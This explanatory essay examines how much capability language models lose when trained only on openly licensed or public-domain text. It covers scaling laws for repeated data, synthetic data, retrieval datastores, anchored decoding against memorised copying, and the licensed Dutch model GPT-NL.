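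Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, but he still thought books were valuable for training. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta's staff called books the best resource they could think of, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Chhabria wrote that a model trained only on public-domain books would "presumably" lag significantly behind one that also had copyrighted ones. He inferred this from the general rule that more text makes a better model, and he cited no experiment that compared the two. His source for the rule was a declaration by Ungar, a witness for Meta, which Meta also cited for its claim that any one book is negligible.

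### One book and all books

Ungar wasn't contradicting himself. Let V(S) be a model's score after training on a collection S. The marginal value of one book *b* is the score lost by removing only that book:

V(S) − V(S without *b*).

The collective value of a whole class of books B is the score lost by removing all of them at once:

V(S) − V(S without B).

The collective value of a set of books generally isn't the sum of their marginal values, because books overlap. Suppose 500 gardening books explain how to prune roses and nothing else in the corpus does. Removing any one of them wouldn't affect the model's ability to explain rose pruning, so each has a marginal value of zero for that skill, but removing all 500 would leave the model unable to explain it.

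Even without overlap, a single book's share would be too small to measure. All the Norwegian books raised the total score by 3.2%. Divided equally among 492,000 books, that is about 0.0000065% each, roughly nine thousand times smaller than the 0.06% in Meta's evidence. If every book added 0.06%, a hundred novels would account for the whole 6% gain that Meta measured from fiction. The 0.06% figure is best read as the limit of what the experiment could detect.

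Removing one book at a time also means choosing to value each book separately rather than as part of a group. Vincent argues in a blog post that the 0.06% figure matters only if every author bargains alone. He mentions Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each book with its average contribution across every possible order of adding the books. In the gardening example, each book would get one five-hundredth of the credit, and the shares would add up to the full value. But Vincent thinks no formula can settle the right group size, because it depends on how well authors and publishers can organise. He would measure the value of firms, interest groups and whole economic sectors. The Norwegian study, which a government commissioned to plan payments to authors, does roughly this.

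Books still wouldn't all contribute equally. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* describes a study in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of that book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a copyright lawsuit against Meta. Memorisation isn't the same as usefulness, but the model clearly retained far more of some books than others.

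Training on a particular book can also help a model a great deal with questions about that book. Jia and Nagaraj tested several models on 12,916 books by hiding a name in a passage and asking the model to supply it. Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* reports that GPT models did 21% to 23% better on books that were in Books3, a pirated collection. Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama did 7% to 9% better, and the smallest Llama showed no effect. The gains were larger for obscure books, which have fewer online reviews and summaries that could substitute for the text. Sag objects to treating this as a gain in performance, as the study does. Supplying a minor character's name is closer to recall than to general ability, though a reader who asks a chatbot about an obscure novel would notice the difference.

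### Long texts and style

Almost every score so far comes from short questions with short answers, which may be the wrong tests for books. Chhabria wrote in his order that developers value books because they are "long but consistent", in the words of one of Meta's experts. They teach a model to keep track of a long conversation or document. He also found plenty of evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at writing at length, and BoolQ and SocialIQA don't measure either ability.

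The Norwegian models couldn't have shown this benefit. They processed text in stretches of 2,048 tokens, only a few pages, so none of them processed the first and last chapters of a novel together. The only measure of their writing was based on repeated words, sentence length and long words, and training on fiction gave the best score. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and of how well a model follows a plot.

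Style is just as hard to score. In their filing against Meta, the authors said its staff routinely gave "creativity" as their reason for wanting novels, and that senior scientists discussed training models to write like Kurt Vonnegut and William Faulkner. Chhabria replied that copyright doesn't protect style. That settles the legal point but doesn't show how much novels improve a model's prose. A better test would be to train two models that can process a whole book at once, one with modern novels in its training data and one without, and ask readers to compare the models' stories.

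## Does the loss grow with scale?

Kandpal and colleagues compared small models that were each trained on 28 billion tokens, about a sixteenth of the filtered Common Pile. Leading developers now train on more than a thousand times as many tokens as those models used. There is far less open text than that, so the loss from training only on open text could grow with the size of the run, even if each open document were as useful as a web document.

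### How much open text there is

Kandpal and colleagues kept 1.84 terabytes of text after filtering, or about 460 billion distinct tokens at four bytes each. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 78 times as many, and Langlais and colleagues give a range of 14 to 36 trillion for recent models whose makers publish the figure. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens even for the smallest Qwen3, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Small models are cheap to run, so developers find it worthwhile to train them for a long time.

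Comma-1T's trillion training tokens include several passes over some sources. The table groups the 30 sources by number of passes in the main training mixture.

| Passes | Sources | Distinct tokens used | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Research papers, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, openly licensed web pages and 15 smaller or similar sources | 123 billion | 735 billion |
| Four | Volunteer-archived wikis | 3 billion | 14 billion |
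| Two | Program code | 65 billion | 130 billion |
| One | Biomedical papers, court decisions, old books, YouTube transcripts | 77 billion | 77 billion |
| A quarter | Patents, US government publications, two library collections | 48 billion | 48 billion |

Nearly three quarters of the training tokens came from 123 billion distinct tokens that the team considered worth repeating six times. Without the repetition, that text would equal about 1/300 of the tokens used to train Qwen3.

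Comma-2T was trained on the same mixture twice, which made twelve passes over the favoured sources. Its cool-down phase added as many as four more passes over small sources such as open textbooks, news and recipes, which seems to explain the maximum of 16 passes that Kandpal and colleagues report.

Looser filters would yield more text, but less than the raw size suggests, because almost two thirds of the unfiltered Common Pile's nearly 1.9 trillion tokens are program code. Common Corpus is larger, at two trillion tokens in many languages, but the two totals can't simply be added because both draw on sources such as Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Langlais and colleagues write that Common Corpus is so far only large enough to train small models.

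### The scaling law for repeated data

Researchers predict the value of more text with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many cheap training runs. The standard one, called the Chinchilla law after a 2022 model from Google's DeepMind, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average prediction error per token on text it hasn't seen, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict the next word. The other two terms are the error added by having too small a model and too little text, and they shrink as N and D grow, respectively. The formula assumes that no training text is repeated.

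In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) extended it to repeated text. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, mostly on portions of the web corpus C4. They reasoned that a model has already learned something from a passage the first time, so each repeat teaches it a little less. If each pass is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the previous one, then U distinct tokens with R repeats are worth

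D′ = U · [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R]

fresh tokens. They replaced this sum with a close approximation,

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)), where R\* = (1 − δ)/δ,

and used D′ in place of D. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R\* = 15.39, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

A few repeats therefore do very little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. Benchmark scores didn't drop with up to four passes either. Beyond about 16 passes, further repetition brought almost no benefit.

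For the Common Pile's 460 billion tokens, four passes means R = 3, so

D′ = 460 + 460 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 1,714 billion.

The model processes 1,840 billion tokens, which are as useful as 1,714 billion fresh ones, or 7% fewer. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + R\*), or 16.39 times the number of distinct tokens. The table applies the formula to three amounts of open text.

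| Distinct open tokens | Worth after 4 passes | Worth after 16 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 billion (the sources Comma-1T repeated six times) | 0.46 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 460 billion (the filtered Common Pile) | 1.7 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 7.5 trillion |
| 2 trillion (Common Corpus) | 7.5 trillion | 21 trillion | 33 trillion |

Training on the Common Pile for as many tokens as Qwen3 would take 78 passes over the data and be equivalent to training on 7.5 trillion fresh tokens, about a fifth of what Alibaba had. The limit for Common Corpus looks much higher, but the formula treats all distinct tokens as equally useful, and models trained on Common Corpus were weaker than models trained on the Common Pile for the same number of tokens.

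With the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, a fivefold shortage of effective tokens would raise L by only about 0.02. A model with 8 billion parameters would reach an L of about 2.17 after one pass through the 460 billion tokens, 2.09 after 78 passes and 2.07 after 36 trillion fresh tokens. Repetition would recover about four fifths of the difference between one pass and the fresh tokens.

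That estimate is probably too favourable to open text. It extrapolates the scaling law to 40 times as many tokens as the longest training run used to fit it. The law also compares repeated C4 with fresh C4, so it assumes that the missing text is of the same kind as the available text. Six more passes through the research papers can't replace the blogs and tutorials that a licence rule excludes. Doubling Comma's training barely raised its score on everyday scenes.

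### What later work changed

The 2023 formula can't represent performance getting worse with more passes over the same data, only levelling off. After too many passes, a real model overfits, meaning that it learns the quirks of particular documents and predicts new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen, so they removed those runs before fitting their formula.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on FineWeb and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, repeated tokens count as fully fresh in the Chinchilla law, and the developer then adds

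P · R · N/U

to the loss, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. In the more detailed versions, which fit the results better, it grows faster than in proportion to either.

The best theoretical reason to expect the loss to grow with scale is that repeating data hurts larger models more. A model with 7 billion parameters has 0.015 parameters for each of the Common Pile's 460 billion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters would have 2.2. Even in the simplest version of this theory, the penalty for each extra pass over the data would be about 140 times as large for the larger model. A web-trained model with enough fresh text would avoid this penalty at either size.

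Lovelace and colleagues checked their law against competing formulas by training a model with the size and number of passes that each formula predicted would be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, the 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes. Their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model predicted new text better (a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3, where lower is better). Across their three tests, the best models had 1.4 to 4.4 parameters per distinct token and made only three to five passes. If that pattern holds for much larger runs, a trillion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile would stop benefiting from repetition long before reaching the old ceiling of 7.5 trillion tokens.

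Better training settings can offset much of the damage. The most effective single change is stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so reduces memorisation of details. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kandpal and colleagues had already raised it to 0.2 for Comma after seeing slightly better results, which they thought might be due to the repetition in their data.

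*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual value, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions helped further. Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe, which also repeats its data, would do with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to unlimited numbers of ever larger models raised the multiplier to 5.17.

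Such a group of models takes a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues also got most of its benefit from a single model. They had eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained one model of the same size on a mix of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the group's advantage. The eight models had learned only from the permitted 200 million tokens, so this kind of synthetic text brings in no outside writing.

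If the 5.17 multiplier held for the Common Pile, its 460 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 2.4 trillion. Kim and colleagues expect the multiplier to persist, but the largest supply they tested was 1.6 billion tokens, nearly 300 times smaller. Scaling up their best group of models in proportion to the data would mean training five models of about three trillion parameters each. That would take on the order of 10,000 times the computing used for Comma-1T, so only the richest developers could consider it.

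Other improvements have been smaller. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested a method that randomly hides parts of the training text, on top of strong weight decay, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The estimated gain was equivalent to 1.3 times as much distinct text. Adding code may help more. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python programs into scarce English text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. Code is plentiful under open licences, so this suits developers who use only open text, although Comma's mixture already contained a good deal of code.

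### Is the supply growing?

The amount of open text is growing quite fast. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. They based this on sources with reliable creation dates, leaving out old books and court decisions. If the collection doubled in the five years to the end of 2024, it grew by about 15% a year. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining quadruples each year.

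Growing at 15% a year, the Common Pile would need about three decades to reach the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba has already used. It could take even longer, because most of the unfiltered collection is code, little of which survived filtering. Usable prose could grow much more slowly than the collection as a whole.

Access can also shrink while the licences stay the same. In July 2024 Stack Exchange, one of Comma's main sources, stopped posting its data to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Users can still export each site's data separately, but Kandpal and colleagues found that the new exports lacked many questions. They combined the last official copy with copies that volunteers had uploaded.

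Nobody has collected all the open text. Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox", in which major open sources are hard to find online and even rarer in the usual training sets. Many sit in large PDF archives that web crawlers mostly skip. Collecting more of this text could increase the supply faster than new writing does, but most of the additions would be reports, theses and scanned books.

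### Supply by language

Most languages have far less open text than English. German is relatively well supplied, with about 154 billion openly licensed tokens in German Commons, a 2025 collection. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, which is large for historical Polish but tiny by modern training standards.

Enlarging a small supply of licensed and public-domain text takes a lot of work, as the example of Dutch shows. Common Corpus has about 8 billion Dutch tokens, mostly from texts about 140 years old. For the *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) worked with Dutch archives and other institutions to assemble 36 billion tokens that no other training corpus contained. Some of these tokens are machine translations of transcripts from English and Spanish YouTube videos. The team excluded Wikipedia because of its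 share-alike licence and instead used a language model to reword facts from Wikidata, a public-domain database.

The same team built a tool that finds Creative Commons licences on web pages and ran it on seven Common Crawl snapshots. The counts below include duplicates and pages the team later rejected, so they are upper limits for those snapshots.

| Language | Web pages with a Creative Commons licence, in tokens |
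|---|---|
| English | 87.5 billion |
| Spanish | 22.5 billion |
| French | 12.4 billion |
| Italian | 11.9 billion |
| German | 11.4 billion |
| Dutch | 2.8 billion |
| Afrikaans | 0.4 billion |
| Frisian | 0.2 billion |

Dutch news publishers hold far more text than this. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that they would supply over 20 billion tokens under an agreement, more than half the size of the whole open Dutch collection.

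In the smallest languages, text is scarce whatever licence rule a developer follows. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering a web crawl for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves on the order of 100 million tokens. Kim and colleagues used a similar amount in their experiments, so their methods may already be useful for these languages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites evidence that good text in another language can partly make up for the shortage. This fits the Norwegian experiment, in which starting from a mostly English model helped more than adding the national library's copyrighted books and newspapers. A developer bound by a licence rule could also train on English text, but only on text that is openly licensed or in the public domain.

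### The largest models so far

The language model with the most parameters trained only on open text appears to be the base version of talkie, with 13 billion, apart from a few later documents that were accidentally included in its corpus. Comma-2T used the most computing, about four times as much as talkie, to train 7 billion parameters on two trillion tokens. GPT-NL, the Dutch model, was trained from scratch on nearly two trillion lawfully acquired tokens, according to the technology news site IO+, but these include the publishers' articles, which are not open.

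Langlais and colleagues trained a smaller open model for longer. It has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on all of Common Corpus once and on a filtered part of it three more times, for about five trillion tokens in total. They also trained a model with 350 million parameters on about one trillion tokens. The table compares both with Google's Gemma 3 models of similar size on three multilingual tests. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50% on average. The model has to choose the grammatical sentence in MultiBLiMP, the ending that fits a short everyday story in XStoryCloze, and the more likely cause or effect of an event in XCOPA.

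| Model | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open text, 350 million parameters | 77.4 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 76.2 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| Open text, 1.2 billion | 79.7 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 79.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 |

The open models match Gemma on grammar at both sizes. On everyday stories, their deficit grows from 2.4 points at the smaller size to 6.8 at the larger, and on cause and effect from 1.1 to 5.2. This growth may not mean that the loss increases with scale, because the smaller models had barely learned these tasks, which left little room for a gap. Google's training recipe also differed in ways unrelated to licences.

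In the independent comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, Comma's deficit on everyday scenes was larger than in the original experiment, after more than ten times as much training. The two studies also used different recipes, so the increase may not be due to the extra training. Scarcity can't explain it, because training on 300 billion tokens would have covered even the favoured sources less than twice. A difference in the kind of text can widen the gap by itself, because longer training lets a model learn more of what one corpus contains and the other lacks.

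No published experiment seems to have separated the two effects at a large size. Researchers have not trained matched models of more than 1.7 billion parameters on modern open text and web text. Talkie and its twin are much larger, but that comparison is between old and new text. Nobody appears to have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on open text alone, or applied the heavy weight decay and averaging of Kim and colleagues to an open corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. A useful next step would be to train pairs of models at several sizes. One model in each pair would train on all the open text, for as many passes as help, and the other on web text without repetition. The change in the gap between them as size increases would show how much scarcity adds.

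### Does reinforcement learning reduce the need for text?

Many developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, software checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Because the model generates its own training examples, the developer needs problems and checkers instead of more documents. A shortage of open text should therefore matter less in mathematics and programming.

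Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Comma solves a fair number of short programming tasks, which provides plenty of successes to reward, but talkie's base model solves only the simplest. Reinforcement learning would help least with everyday scenes, where models trained on open text are weakest, because no program can easily check whether a description of someone cleaning a bicycle makes sense.

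Work on fine-tuning with worked solutions suggests that the later stages of training need little text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over 200 worked solutions with a single pass over much larger sets, keeping the number of training steps equal. Repetition produced better results in competition mathematics and advanced science, and the model retained more of its earlier knowledge. But that model, Olmo 3 7B, had already been trained on an enormous amount of web text, so the result doesn't show that 200 solutions would do as much for a model first trained on a narrower range of text.

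Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving Comma and a web-trained twin the same reinforcement learning. The closest result comes from training talkie and its twin on software repair, but that used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and both models still failed too often for a clear comparison.

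## Can synthetic text, retrieval or paid licences make up the loss?

Repeating permitted text can't teach a model about subjects the text doesn't cover, so developers who use only permitted text need another way to cover them. Researchers have added text written by other models, let a model look up restricted text while it runs, paired an open model with a web-trained one, and negotiated licences with publishers. Synthetic text has produced the most striking gains, but mainly in mathematics and programming, which small models don't learn well from ordinary web text either. It has done little to improve models' everyday common sense.

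### Synthetic text

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 211 billion tokens. Its largest source is Wikipedia, and the rest includes scientific papers, patents, government pages and code. The team added a large amount of instruction and reasoning data, such as requests with answers, mathematics problems with worked solutions, and programming exercises. Language models wrote much of this material. The team required these models to have an open licence, such as Apache, and to work from openly licensed or public-domain text.

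MixtureVitae trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with the recipe from the nine-corpus comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues. Nezhurina also worked on MixtureVitae, so that comparison was not an outside check on this corpus. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the largest models solved. GSM8K contains school word problems, HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. DCLM is a filtered web corpus.

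| Training corpus | Training tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 53 | 32 | 38 | 19 |
| Comma | 300 billion | 6 | 13 | 22 | 19 |
| Common Corpus | 300 billion | 2 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| C4 | 300 billion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| DCLM | 300 billion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| SmolLM2 (a finished model, different recipe) | 11 trillion | 31 | 1 | 35 | 18 |

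The exercises account for nearly all of the lead in mathematics. In a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens, removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data cut the GSM8K score from 47% to 3% and the MBPP score from 34% to 14%. Removing the web pages instead left the scores at 41% and 33%.

The web corpora in the table contain no comparable set of exercises. Adding the same exercises to FineWeb-Edu would probably raise its scores a lot too, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. Their results show how much practice material helps a small model, not that training on permitted text improves mathematics more than training on web text.

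MixtureVitae nearly ties with FineWeb-Edu on general tests because of its results on exam questions, school science and questions about short passages, where it clearly beats the other permitted corpora. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which cover everyday scenes and practical problems, it only matches Comma, and both trail the web corpora. This loss needs a remedy most, and hundreds of millions of documents, including many exercises, didn't reduce it. Synthetic tutorials and stories about daily life might work better, since even the few exercises in the Comma mixture seemed to help on HellaSwag.

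MixtureVitae's lead over the other permitted corpora widened as the models grew from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the widening is probably because very small models score close to chance on many of these tests, whatever their training data. The study does not show whether the trend continues in models large enough to be useful.

A corpus full of exercises may also contain the test questions. Nguyen and colleagues searched it for 13-word sequences that also appeared in the tests, ignoring very common sequences. About a third of MBPP's 500 problems had a match, as did 6% of GSM8K's. After the team dropped those problems from the tests, the model still scored 38% on MBPP, and its GSM8K score rose from 53% to 54%. The team also trained a model without three parts of the corpus that contained 27% of the suspect documents, and that model's MMLU performance held up.

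These checks make copied answers an unlikely explanation for the scores. But a search for matching words can't find a problem that a model has reworded, and the corpus deliberately includes GSM8K's own practice problems. So the 53% may reflect skill at one familiar kind of problem more than general mathematical ability.

### Does synthetic text count as licensed?

An Apache licence on a model lets anyone use the model but grants no rights in the books and web pages the model was trained on. The Common Pile excluded synthetic text because of this concern. Some of MixtureVitae's instruction data comes from Microsoft's Phi-3, whose training data included web pages.

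The best argument for accepting such text is that copyright protects how an author expresses something, not facts or methods, so a new solution to a new equation doesn't copy anyone's prose. A developer can also record which model wrote each document and the material it started from. Some synthetic text doesn't need a language model at all. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems and linear equations with step-by-step solutions.

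The argument against synthetic text is that a model can reproduce text it has memorised, which then enters the corpus under a licence the original author never granted. Paraphrases carry a similar risk, because a close paraphrase of a copyrighted article may still infringe, and the article's owner would find it harder to recognise. MixtureVitae includes rewritten pages from two web collections, and it selects its web pages partly by searching for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA", which can let in pages that are not under that licence.

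For a developer worried about lawsuits, the safety of synthetic text will depend on its kind, and worked equations look much safer than rewritten articles. The argument against using synthetic text is stronger when the goal is to measure lost capability, because if a web-trained model wrote it, unlicensed text has helped to teach the skill, even though the new model never read that unlicensed text directly. Synthetic text can also pass on other traits of the model that wrote it.

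A fairer test would produce the synthetic text with a model trained only on permitted text. Comma, for example, could generate exercises, and software could discard those with wrong answers. Kim and colleagues showed on a small scale that models can improve a successor without outside text. Nobody appears to have tried this with a large open corpus.

### Retrieval from a removable store

Min and colleagues proposed SILO, a system in which the model trains only on permitted text and retrieves restricted text from a separate datastore when it runs. An owner who objects can have a document deleted from the datastore, which ends its influence on the model's output. Removing that influence is much harder when the model has been trained on the document.

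To build the store, software runs the model over the restricted text. For every token, it saves that token together with a list of 2,048 numbers representing the words before it. When the model is writing, the software turns the words so far into a similar list, finds the closest matches in the store and looks at which tokens followed them. It then blends those tokens with the model's own prediction:

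P(next token) = λ · P(model) + (1 − λ) · P(store),

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the store holds thousands of clinical notes, for example, the words that doctors usually write after "the patient was discharged" become more likely.

Min and colleagues compared a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on public-domain text and material under permissive software licences with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average surprise L. It is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token, so lower is better.

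| Text to predict | SILO without store | SILO with store | Pythia | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Program code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% |
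| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% |
| **Average** | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 91% |

The 91% average hides shortfalls on some kinds of text, because large gains on clinical notes, news and emails offset them. On the four kinds of text where SILO still trails Pythia, the store closed only about 55% of the gap. Books benefited least, perhaps because novels repeat one another's wording less often than clinical notes do.

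The comparison also favours SILO because each of its stores came from the same collection as the text to be predicted, while Pythia had no store. Pythia improved too when the researchers gave it one. When they replaced SILO's own model with Pythia but kept the same method of searching the store, predictions improved a lot. This suggests that most of the remaining error came from what SILO's model had never learned, and that retrieval can't fully make up for it.

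A simpler form of retrieval, which finds a similar passage and pastes it into the prompt, closed only 27% of the gap. But it is faster and works with any model, and a better model might use the passage better.

The store also helped on ten classification tasks, mostly sorting texts by topic or judging whether a review was positive. SILO's average rose from 57.0% to 71.1%, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%. None of these tasks tests practical common sense the way HellaSwag and PIQA do, so retrieval remains untested on the clearest weakness of openly trained models.

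A datastore also doesn't make restricted text free to use. The developer still copies the text and uses it to produce answers, and Min and colleagues say their method lowers the legal risk without removing it. A developer might need a licence for the store instead of for training. Paul Keller argues in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) that owners have real bargaining power when a system uses their work to answer questions.

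### Anchoring a web-trained model to an open one

Anchored Decoding, the method for which He and colleagues built TinyComma, uses an open model to restrain a web-trained one. At each step, both models assign probabilities to the next token. The software picks a compromise that stays as close as possible to the web-trained model's prediction, *r*, without moving more than a set distance from the open model's prediction, *s*. The distance of a compromise *p* from *s* is

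D(p ‖ s) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/s(y)),

summed over every possible next token *y*. It is zero when the two predictions agree and grows when *p* favours tokens that the open model considers unlikely. A memorised sentence produces just this pattern, because the web-trained model is nearly certain of each word and the open model is not.

Suppose only two words are possible. The web-trained model gives the memorised word a 99% chance, and the open model gives it 1%. Following the web-trained model exactly would put the output 4.5 units of distance from the open model. If the software allows only one unit, it has to lower the chance of the memorised word to about 36%. Ten such words in a row would then have a probability of about 1 in 27,000, compared with 90% for the web-trained model alone.

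The user sets a budget for the total distance over the whole passage. The software spreads it evenly over the tokens and saves whatever it doesn't use for later. If the prompt looks memorised, the software starts with a debt, because He and colleagues found that copying tends to begin early. They proved that the total distance can't exceed the budget.

That guarantee limits distance from the open model rather than copying itself, so a system can save up unused budget and spend it on copying a passage. Suppose the budget grows by one unit per token, and the open model gives each token of a memorised passage a 1-in-20 chance. Copying a token with certainty then uses about three units. A system that had saved 100 units could in principle copy about 50 tokens exactly, since the budget keeps growing as it copies. The guarantee is also only as good as the open model, because reproducing a passage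 that slipped into that model's training data would use little of the budget.

To test the method, He and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extracts from 16 copyrighted novels that models have probably memorised. They measured how much of Llama's extra copying, compared with the open model, each method removed. They also had a model rate the text's fluency from 1 to 5, and used web searches to check what share of the claims in generated biographies had support. The table gives the best scores at settings that removed at least 75% of the extra copying.

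| System | Supported claims | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| Llama anchored to TinyComma | 53% | 4.0 |
| Comma 7B alone | 16% | 4.1 |
| Llama anchored to Comma 7B | 52% | 4.2 |

He and colleagues describe this quality as close to Llama's own. The best rival method with TinyComma reached 44% and 3.8, and telling the models not to reproduce copyrighted text barely reduced copying. Llama with TinyComma ran only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone. Tighter budgets reduce quality more, because they keep the text closer to what the open model would have written.

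In the bottom two rows, Comma writes almost as fluently as the combined system, but adding the web-trained Llama more than triples its share of supported claims. Llama has ten times as many parameters as Comma, so its training text explains only part of the gain.

The drawback of Anchored Decoding as a remedy for the loss is that someone must still train a model on unlicensed text. It can protect authors from having their sentences reproduced, but it does nothing for an author who objects to the training itself. He et al. also say that staying within the budget does not certify that the output is free of infringement.

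### Buying the rights

The Dutch model GPT-NL is the fullest published test of training partly on licensed archives. TNO, the Dutch research organisation that leads the project, began developing it in 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer. News publishers supplied archives from more than 30 titles, which the project expected to double its high-quality Dutch text, according to Silicon Canals. The rest of the corpus is openly licensed, public-domain or otherwise authorised text.

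De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Pipeline* that the model has 26 billion parameters and finished its main training in December 2025. They tested it in both languages with EuroEval, a European set of benchmarks. The scores below are from before instruction training. The tests use different scales, and guessing scores about zero on those in the last three rows.

| Skill | English | Dutch |
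|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews | 58 | 90 |
| Summarising | 67 | 61 |
| Reading comprehension | 66 | 51 |
| Finding names in text | 38 | 36 |
| Recognising correct grammar | 17 | 19 |
| Knowledge | 10 | 2 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 3 | −2 |

The model judges Dutch book reviews well, but it does no better than guessing on Dutch tests of knowledge and everyday scenes. The format may be partly to blame, because some of these tests require a single-letter answer. But the model also scored near chance on a different version of the Dutch HellaSwag test, which seems to have required no letter. That is a strangely poor result for a model of this size. It has clearly learned some practical common sense, because it scored about 80% on English PIQA during training. A fault in the machine-translated HellaSwag test is as plausible an explanation as a gap in the training text.

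Keller compared GPT-NL with the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, which was trained on web data excluding opt-outs. Apertus scored 41 on the Dutch knowledge test where GPT-NL scored about 2, and it also did better on grammar, reading comprehension and summarising. Keller concludes that excluding web text that lacks explicit permission is limiting GPT-NL's performance. He concedes that the comparison isn't controlled, and the two projects differ greatly. Apertus was trained on about eight times as many tokens. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) puts GPT-NL's starting budget at €13.5 million and its team at around 25 people.

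The project's managers are more positive in the same TNO report, where they say that GPT-NL already summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", but they give no figures. Open Future notes that a Dutch summarising score of 61 is about what a small model gets when it can't summarise Dutch well.

These results are weak evidence about the value of the licensed articles. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the forensic institute's part of the project until September 2025, estimates that GPT-NL had less than 55 billion tokens of Dutch. One web collection that the project declined to use has over 150 billion. The news archives may have helped considerably but still left the model short of text. Measuring their contribution would require a second model trained without them, like the paired models in the Norwegian study, and the project doesn't appear to have trained one.

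GPT-NL is also a limited test of whether money can buy the missing text, because the publishers received nothing in advance. Instead, they and the other contributors will share half of the net licence revenue. A small public project could therefore afford the archives, but the owners' payment depends on the model's success. Keller warns that half the revenue of an uncompetitive model may be very little. He proposes a compulsory levy on all commercial models trained on public text, which would pay more owners but take away their right to refuse.

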